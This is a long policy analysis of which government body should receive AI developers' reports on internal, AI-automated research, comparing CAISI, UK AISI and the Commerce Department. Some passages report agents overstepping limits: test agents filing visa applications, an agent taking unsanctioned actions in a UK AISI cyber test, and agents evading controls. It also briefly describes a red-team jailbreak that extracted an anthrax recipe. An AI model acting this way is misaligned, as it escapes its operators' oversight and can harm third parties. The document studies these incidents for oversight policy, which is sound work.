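# Choosing the government body that receives reports on AI developers' internal research

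## What the reports contain and what a recipient does with them

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This description comes from the *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's research body for AI risks, published in November 2026. The practice is usually called automated AI R&D, meaning that AI systems rather than people carry out research and development on AI. It makes up a growing part of the developers' internal research, and outsiders see little of it. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented one outside account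 of the work as a rare look.

Some laws already require developers to report to government on what they do with models internally, and a number of proposals would go much further, usually with the reports kept confidential. Every such scheme needs a recipient, the government body to which a developer must or may send the report. The recipient need not be the body that enforces the duty. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the candidates include a small technical institute in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department's laboratories, the intelligence agencies, offices of state governments and regulators that Congress has yet to create. They differ in expertise, secrecy and independence from the industry, and how much each difference matters depends on what the reports contain.

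### Why internal research has reports of its own

Most of what the public learns about a model comes out when the developer releases it and publishes test results. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for months, a practice called internal deployment. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says there is already evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. A report due at release comes too late for those cases, and too late for anyone to follow what the model has meanwhile contributed to its successor.

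Automating research can also speed up every other risk. Faster research brings forward capabilities with hostile uses, such as offensive hacking or the misuse of biology, and the AI Security Institute warns that it could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. The ARI blueprint similarly argues that safety standards that a regulator revises on a fixed cycle work only if the technology moves no faster than the cycle. It adds that human oversight of research diminishes as automation grows, which increases the need for orderly disclosure while leaving less time to set it up.

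Researchers disagree about how far this has gone. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report, that some observers see the growing role of AI in the companies' research as evidence that full automation is coming. UK AISI sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up. The most direct measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It estimated that the abilities of models from Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI itself might account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the second figure uncertain and said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. These findings appear in Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze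 propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR could not have reached them from published test results alone; it needed 11 weeks, confidential research, interviews and performance data on unreleased models.

ARI argues that the disagreement over whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or to a loop that stalls is another reason for disclosure, because the government should be able to see the evidence as it accumulates. This is right, but the filings ARI has in mind mainly record how much of the research AI systems do, and the disagreement is about how much faster the research goes as a result. To learn anything about the speedup, a recipient would have to read the filings alongside results from capability tests.

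### A filing under the August 2026 blueprint

The blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 10 August 2026 contains an unusually concrete design for such reports. The reporting duty would apply to a handful of "covered developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and have also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The duty applies to companies rather than single models because, as the group had already argued in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the capabilities of current systems come from a combination of baseline models, computing power and the software built around them. This choice is almost unavoidable for internal research, because companies carry out the research and it may involve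 many models at once.

Each covered developer would file a report every quarter. The statute would set four broad categories of disclosure, including one for safety, evaluation and oversight, and leave subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. The central figure in each category is the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Developers may add their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI systems replaced, but may not substitute them for that figure, because computing records are far easier for an examiner to check than estimates of saved labour. The report must also give the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined and assess human review against a fixed test of meaningful oversight.

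An invented example shows why the two shares should be reported together. Suppose that in the first quarter a developer's AI agents use 30% of the computing power in one category and make 10,000 changes to the company's research code, of which staff examine 2,000. In the second quarter the agents use 45% and make 40,000 changes, of which staff examine 2,400. Staff examined more changes than before, but the share they examined fell from 20% to 6%. A recipient could not have seen that drop from the computing share or the number of reviews.

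Whether 6% is too low is a matter of judgement, and the blueprint lists conditions to guide it. People should be able to step in before an output enters the wider research process, and should do so in practice. The volume and speed of the outputs should still permit a real assessment of each one. The supervisor should have enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and the review procedures should keep material control in human hands. A company could report a high rate of review and still fail these conditions, for example if one engineer approved several hundred changes a day. The computing share is also hard to measure consistently. If a person approves a plan in the morning and an agent works on it until night, one developer might count the run as autonomous and another as supervised. Figures from two companies will not be comparable until somebody writes the measurement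 rules, which takes a close knowledge of how the companies work.

Between quarterly filings, a developer that discovers a material shift in the automation of its research would have four business days to report it, along with any response the shift triggered under the company's own safety framework. Without this rule, a change on the day after a quarterly filing could go unreported for three months. The blueprint sets no numerical test for what counts as material.

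The group took the pattern from American securities law, under which public companies file a quarterly report (form 10-Q) and a prompt notice of major events (form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, had earlier looked to securities filings as a channel for AI disclosure, hoping that standard disclosures would build trust as they had in financial markets. Investors, journalists and competitors also read a company's securities filings, and some of them will notice what the commission's staff overlook. But filings under the ARI blueprint are confidential, so nobody else can catch what the recipient misses.

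Some of the information would be made public. Developers would publish summaries for the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, which the blueprint treats as less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would publish aggregate findings in an annual report. Everything else would stay under security controls suited to its sensitivity, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets. Even the aggregate findings would need some care, because with so few companies reporting, a published average could help one developer estimate its rivals' figures.

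A developer would face a penalty for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would have protection if it corrected its own errors in good faith. Findings from the filings could still lead to stricter reporting duties for the company, help show whether it has complied with its own safety framework, and inform the next round of standards. The company's lawyers will consider all of this when they draft the filings.

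The blueprint leaves the recipient open. One authority, such as the Commerce Department, could hold all the functions, or several federal bodies could share them. For examining developers, the blueprint also mentions the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. The group had been more specific in May. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, it wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical institute within the Commerce Department that was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, to lead the development of requirements for reviewing new models, and a permanent office in the same department to enforce them. That recommendation concerned testing before release, so it doesn't settle who should read quarterly reports on research.

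*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 26 October by Nextgov and Defense One, covers a later ARI framework specifically about disclosure. According to the article's summary, the framework would give "Washington" a closer look at the role of AI in developing new models, while a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was shaping the government's relations with developers. The mention of the task force does not establish that it would receive the disclosures. Which body the framework names, if any, remains unconfirmed.

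### Periodic, material-change and incident reports

"Reporting" covers several activities, though proposals often treat it as one. A periodic report, such as the quarterly filing above, is seldom urgent. It is useful because it can be compared with the previous quarter's report and with other companies' reports, so the recipient needs analysts who stay in their posts, consistent definitions and a good archive. If five developers were covered, the recipient would get twenty such reports a year. A small staff could read that many closely, so expertise would matter more than the number of staff.

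A material-change report becomes less useful with each week that passes. The recipient needs someone on duty who can tell a real shift in research practice from a change in bookkeeping, is allowed to call the developer with questions, and knows which senior official to alert. The blueprint would let designated officials immediately halt a dangerous activity, including internal deployment. The order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A report that only records a jump in automation would be unlikely to meet that standard, but it can prompt an examination early enough to find out whether something more serious is happening.

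Incident reports follow a harmful or dangerous event, such as a model evading its developer's controls, and the recipient's first task may have little to do with research. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that the government told Anthropic to assist the affected entities, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. To handle such an incident, the recipient needs speed, contacts with the owners of the affected systems, and enough authority that a company will answer at once. A machine learning expert who reads quarterly filings does not meet these needs. But a body that receives only incident reports would not learn about the slow fall in human review in the example above, because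 no single event marks it.

One statute can require several of these reports and send them to different readers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a House bill of July 2026 under which all developers would report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones would also publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Publication removes the need for a trusted reader, but a company will disclose less in a document its competitors can read.

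### Five jobs and three kinds of body

Whatever the type of report, the government recipient has five jobs. It must receive the report through a secure channel and follow up with the developer if it is late or incomplete. It must understand the report, which in the invented example means finding out why the rate of review fell and whether the remaining checks cover the dangerous work. It must protect the contents, since a description of how a leading company automates its research would be very useful to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. It must act on what it learns or refer the matter to a body that can. Finally, it must tell other agencies, Congress and perhaps allied governments what they need to know, and give the public what it needs to know in aggregate form.

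Few bodies do all five well. A clearinghouse receives reports, protects them, sorts them and passes them to those who can use them. It makes no finding about the company that sent them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* outlines a similar arrangement. It borrows from the practice of reporting software flaws to those who can fix them, and from the system that assigns each sector of critical infrastructure to a federal agency. The federation also identified the weak point of any clearinghouse, which is that nobody is clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat, so even a well-sorted report can reach an office that does nothing with it.

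An evaluator employs people who can test models and question a developer's methods, but it may have no power to compel an answer. CAISI is the American example. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued for giving it at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. A regulator can demand records, open an examination and impose a penalty, so a company may tell it no more than the law requires.

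Gold Eagle is a voluntary scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that commentators have questioned whether the Treasury Department has the authority to coordinate it, whether the computer-emergency centre CERT/CC can absorb the volume of reports, and whether a single platform full of disclosures would itself become a target. These doubts concern different jobs: coordinating the scheme, processing reports and keeping them secure. More money for CERT/CC would address only the doubt about volume.

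Reports could go to several bodies instead of one that does everything. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential version of this idea, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to actors in government, industry and civil society. Within government, the same approach would send incident reports to a body that can respond at night and quarterly filings to one that can interpret them. But each additional recipient is another place from which a trade secret can leak, and each hand-over takes time and may leave it unclear who must act.

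### Who receives what in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety practices of the largest developers, but the federal schemes in operation are voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) identifies the main federal scheme as a framework under Executive Order 14409, which a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) developed to give the government access to models before release. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering mandatory reports and has until about the start of February 2027 to make its recommendations. Bills in Congress differ on which body would be in charge. One Senate measure, described in September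 in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure.

| Status | Arrangement | What developers provide | Recipient or responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | California's frontier AI law | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | State Office of Emergency Services |
| In force | EU AI Act | Serious-incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office |
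| Enacted | New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Filings under each state's law | State offices |
| Voluntary | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (CNA) | Models for testing | CAISI |
| Voluntary | Executive Order 14409 (De Mooy) | Access to models for up to 30 days before release | NSA-led group |
| Voluntary | Gold Eagle (Faegre Drinker) | Vulnerability reports | CERT/CC, with the Treasury coordinating |
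| Bill | AI Incident Reporting Act (De Mooy) | Reports of serious incidents | Commerce Department, which must notify Congress |
| Bill | House bill of July 2026 (Transformer) | Incident reports; published quarterly assessments of internal deployment | Commerce Department licenses the auditors and can suspend development |
| Bill | Secure AI Development Act, S.5061 (Faegre Drinker) | Models for mandatory review | NSA |
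| Bill | Senate disclosure measure (Gold) | Disclosures by certain AI companies | FTC, as enforcer |

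## The case for a technical safety institute

The body that receives filings on automated research needs to read them alongside capability tests. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, already run such tests before models are released. If they also received the filings, the same staff could compare a jump in a company's computing share with what they had measured in its next model. Their first-hand knowledge of the models would also help them ask the right question when a figure looks odd.

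OpenAI, which would itself have to report, has published the most detailed plan of this kind. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would make CAISI the federal government's main institution for the most capable models. OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI development that AI itself accelerates, and considers it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. CAISI would work with developers, academics, national-security agencies and other governments to find ways to measure it. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements. The assessors would also examine powerful internal deployments and how companies monitor them. CAISI would receive their findings and advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

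Under this plan, the body that writes the measurement rules also reads the results, which helps because anyone who sees five companies' answers will soon find out where a rule is ambiguous. However, a commentary on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, stresses that there is no agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement yet, and that CAISI would develop one with the companies it measures. The lack of a method is a weak argument against CAISI as recipient, since any other body would face the same problem and most would be worse placed to solve it. But the companies would have a say in how they are measured. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with roughly five leading developers, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a market of private assessors, which doesn't yet exist.

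OpenAI has its own interests here. It wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, and mandatory testing by a federal agency would favour large, well-funded companies, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI also has supporters who don't sell AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argued in an interview for Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the American government should be able to do what UK AISI does, because the leading developers are American. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts who can make policy in the public interest. House members of both parties have drafted legislation to give CAISI a permanent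 legal basis and more money.

### CAISI's history and record

The Biden administration launched the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. The main term gives the institute access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

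On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities while paying more attention to AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Almost a year later, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described its core function as largely the same: evaluating leading models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The newest name, CAISSI, replaces "AI" with "super intelligence". A recent executive order tells agencies to make that substitution in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue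 AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing programme on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't break down this total, so it is better evidence of regular contact with the companies than of thorough evaluation.

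In October 2026, through a partnership with CAISI, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Writing the rules for quarterly filings takes the same kind of skill, turning a loosely worded concern into a figure that means the same thing for every company. However, a company's computing records are very different from a chemistry exam, and CAISI has less of a public track record with them.

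No statute establishes CAISI. The executive branch created and renamed it, and a future Commerce Secretary could presumably narrow its work without a vote in Congress. That is an inconvenience for a body that tests models, but it is more serious for one that keeps a confidential archive. The archive would become more valuable each quarter, and someone would have to decide who takes over the files.

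### UK AISI's history and record

The British government also founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025). The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct regulatory powers. It tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers.

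Transformer nevertheless says UK AISI has more influence inside its government than CAISI has. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks, and its findings inform the work of regulators. GCHQ's former chief AI officer became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, and UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An alarming report to UK AISI would therefore need few steps to reach GCHQ or the prime minister, though that depends on who holds which post.

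The AI Security Institute tests models by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot, in various ways, to list the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually obtained a step-by-step recipe. The institute publishes some of its results. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had tested before its release.

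The companies also report what the institute finds. Transformer points out that OpenAI's account of the tests on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of the tests on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. Companies choose what to credit in such documents, so the comparison may be unfair to CAISI. If the gap is real, UK AISI's larger budget and staff are a more likely cause than legal authority, because neither institute has any over the companies.

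### What the companies have agreed to disclose

The American agreements are about models. According to NIST, they provide for government evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and "other research". Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement mentions a duty to describe internal research, report how much of it AI systems carry out, or notify CAISI when a company starts using a model internally.

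The agreements support "other research" and information-sharing, which are broad enough for a company to volunteer all of this. CAISI also learns something about internal deployment indirectly, since it sees some models before the public knows about them. It can find out by testing that such a model writes excellent research code, but not how many copies the company has working on its next model.

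CAISI's own list of tasks doesn't include automated AI R&D. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directed its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". OpenAI's plan would therefore need Congress or the Commerce Secretary to give CAISI a new subject as well as more staff.

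British terms are similarly loose. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* envisages work on the capabilities and security risks of models, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. Public sources do not establish whether UK AISI receives information on internal deployment or automated AI R&D. The exchanges that the institute and the companies have described concern models and their safeguards, and any company that shares more does so by choice. The institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 shows that it studies the subject, but it could have written the primer without a standing right to see any company's figures.

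The institute also has recent experience of the danger. On 28 July 2026 an AI agent took unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's own cyber tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in some runs the agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The institute concluded that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

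On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies ask the companies to share information on "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISI and with a security centre at the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives both definitions.

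Suppose an agent in a training run can't repair a broken tool and writes to an outside company for help without permission. That could be a control incident. If the developer's network gateway blocked the message, it might be a near-miss, which outsiders would learn about only if the developer chose to tell them. If an attacker had planted the instruction in a web page the agent was reading, the action would count as instructed and fall outside the definition. An agent that did its assigned research perfectly and doubled the pace of the project would also fall outside it.

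Even so, the October practices cover more of the companies' internal activity than OpenAI's proposed law would. OpenAI would make incident reports mandatory only for deployed models, and its plan doesn't name a recipient. Under that law, a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped its controls during training. Under the practices, the developer should report the escape to CAISI, but reporting is voluntary.

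### Neither institute can compel a report or act on one

The main objection to both institutes is that developers can legally ignore their requests, and neither institute could order a company to stop if a filing revealed something dangerous. The executive order of June 2026 did not change this for CAISI, since it kept testing before release voluntary and explicitly ruled out a mandatory approval process.

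CAISI's part in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows that a good evaluation may have little effect on government decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI has also lost a director to White House intervention and stopped publishing its reports. None of this concerned a filing on internal research, but such a filing would go to the same office and depend on the same people to take it seriously.

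Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it would have no veto. The developer would decide what to do, and could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It contrasts the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

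Congress can easily answer part of the objection by requiring developers to file with CAISI and having another body penalize those that don't. CAISI would then have a legal claim to the reports without becoming a regulator. Its inability to act is harder to fix. A statute would have to name the official who must respond when CAISI warns of a danger, and set a deadline. OpenAI would have CAISI inform policymakers and coordinate with security agencies, but that doesn't settle who must respond.

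### Whether a body without powers is told more

Supporters can also argue that an institute's lack of powers is an advantage, because companies will tell it more. A company that reports a fall in human review to a regulator may be giving it evidence against the company, so its lawyers will limit the report to what the statute requires. An engineer at the same company might explain to a research institute why the fall happened and which checks the team had dropped, since the institute can't fine anyone and may know how others solved the problem. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes a continuing exchange between industry, researchers and government, meant for learning and prevention, from the formal notice of an incident to a designated authority.

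Some of what developers have disclosed supports the argument. According to CyberScoop, between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the British government prototypes of its safeguard systems, test models without guardrails, internal policy guidance, access to its internal safety-monitoring models and other purpose-built tools. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and describes similar work by CAISI. These collaborations were voluntary, and it is hard to imagine a company volunteering a model without guardrails to an agency that could punish it for what the model did. The example closest to internal research comes from outside government. METR has no powers over anyone, yet it was able to use confidential research when it made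 its estimates for Anthropic.

In the government examples, though, the company benefited because the institute found a weakness in its safeguards that the company could fix before a criminal found it. A company that reports the share of its computing power that agents use gets no such benefit and discloses a valuable secret. A company's openness about safeguards is therefore poor evidence that it would be open about the automation of its research. Legal requirements have so far produced the clearer arrangement for reporting on internal use. California requires risk summaries, and neither institute has announced an equivalent.

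Voluntary disclosure can also stop without warning. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time an Anthropic model had been withheld from UK AISI in this way. Anthropic's reasons remain unconfirmed. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, but OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. UK AISI's lack of powers did not protect its access, and meant it could not require Anthropic to provide the model.

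A refusal of this kind deprives an evaluator of one test, but it would do more damage to a series of quarterly filings, because a company could drop out in the quarter when its figures turned bad. That is a strong reason to make filing compulsory, even if an institute receives the reports. The law could keep some of the candour by protecting truthful disclosures from penalties, as the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation does, and by leaving further conversations between engineers and the institute's staff voluntary.

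Such protection would have to bind other parts of the government as well as CAISI. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its officials were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CAISI can't fine a developer or halt its research, but after the events of June 2026, Anthropic's lawyers will want to know who else in the Commerce Department may read the company's reports.

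## The case for the Commerce Department and its export-control bureau

The Commerce Department has legal powers that CAISI lacks. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad or sharing them with foreigners in the United States. BIS can refuse a licence, investigate violations and penalise them. If Congress required developers to send their reports to the Secretary of Commerce, BIS could enforce that duty while CAISI, which is in the same department, helped to interpret the reports.

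BIS also controls exports of advanced chips, so its staff understand the machines on which developers train their models and deal regularly with the companies that sell computing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. To write such a rule, officials have to work out who is using a computer and for what, and an examiner of quarterly filings on automated research would face much the same question.

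Companies already give BIS commercial secrets in licence applications, which identify customers, quantities and technical details. The export-control statute restricts disclosure of this material, but Congress can obtain it. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The records included figures for Tencent and Alibaba. A developer would have to expect that a future chairman might obtain and release information about its research in the same way.

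The bureau's enforcement record is mixed. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips, until lawyers for Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

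### The reporting duty of 2023

BIS has received reports from AI developers before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to inform the federal government when they trained models above a certain size. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. BIS already used the Act to survey defence suppliers, so it could begin collecting reports without a new statute or agency.

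In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the duty routine. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about the training, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. The schedule and computing threshold resemble those in the August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the questions concerned models and hardware, and the proposal included no question about the share of a company's research that AI systems carried out.

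President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. His administration replaced many of Biden's AI orders with its own, which aimed to speed up development (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). The Federation of American Scientists had warned that a new administration might overturn the reporting duty, or that the courts might reject this use of the Defense Production Act. The episode is good evidence that BIS can start collecting reports quickly, but also that an executive order is too weak a basis for an archive whose value lies in comparing one year with the next.

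### BIS as a clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The federation wrote its proposal while Biden's order was still in force. It believed that BIS was receiving mandatory reports without the assignment or resources to coordinate a response, and that the bureau shared little information with other parts of government. The federation wanted Congress to fund an office within BIS to serve as a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to report, and independent researchers could do so voluntarily.

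In the memo's example, a company finds during development that its model can discover and exploit software flaws without help. The company tells the BIS office, which alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA confirms that the model can break into certain older systems, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the same model to find and repair the flaws. The defenders get a head start because the report arrives before the capability becomes public.

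Separate working groups, each under a lead agency, would handle chemical, biological, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, as well as manipulation and loss of control. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination. The federation estimated that the BIS office would cost $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The cost is low largely because the working groups would do most of the technical analysis.

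Reports on internal research fit this design less well. A developer would disclose its capability test results, its safeguards and the computing power behind the model, but none of the working groups deals specifically with automated AI R&D. The federation made the institute that is now CAISI the interim lead for any capability without a lead agency. If a company reported that agents had taken over much of its research, BIS might therefore forward the report to another office in the same department, contributing little beyond secure delivery. The federation itself listed the institute as an alternative host, partly because companies might worry less about reporting to a body that doesn't regulate them.

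### Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June 2026 that would have the Secretary of Commerce receive reports of AI incidents. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9477, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Moran's office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

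The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give the Secretary 180 days to set the thresholds that determine which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred, or sooner if the danger was imminent. The listed events include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, capabilities that would help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and disasters avoided only by luck.

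Automated research has its own entry. A developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", had shown that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knew or reasonably believed that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. The words "when unprompted" could exclude most of the relevant activity. At a company that automates its research, staff instruct agents to write the code and run the experiments, so a lawyer could argue that the agents never act unprompted. Even under a broader reading, the company would report when it found the capability but might not have to report again as it used the capability more. The fall in human review from 20% to 6% in the invented example would not, by itself, trigger a report unless the Secretary used the power to add categories by regulation.

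The provisions for what happens after a report arrives are more thorough. Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to inform them of any other report. The ten include the leaders of both parties in each chamber, so a Secretary could not easily hide a warning. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, which would have to follow the same limits on using them. It could also inspect records and issue subpoenas. The penalty for a continuing violation would be up to $2 million a day, so a company that reported a week late could owe up to $14 million.

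In return, nobody could use the report as evidence against the company in a lawsuit or prosecution, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. But the Secretary or any other agency could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Some such exception is unavoidable, since a warning is useless if nobody may act on it. But this one is broad enough that BIS could probably use a company's report to restrict that company's model.

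The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. The bill's main ideas may well return, because Moran now co-chairs a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety whose more than two dozen members plan to write AI legislation.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department used its existing powers against Anthropic thirteen days before Moran introduced his bill. On 12 June 2026, Secretary Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

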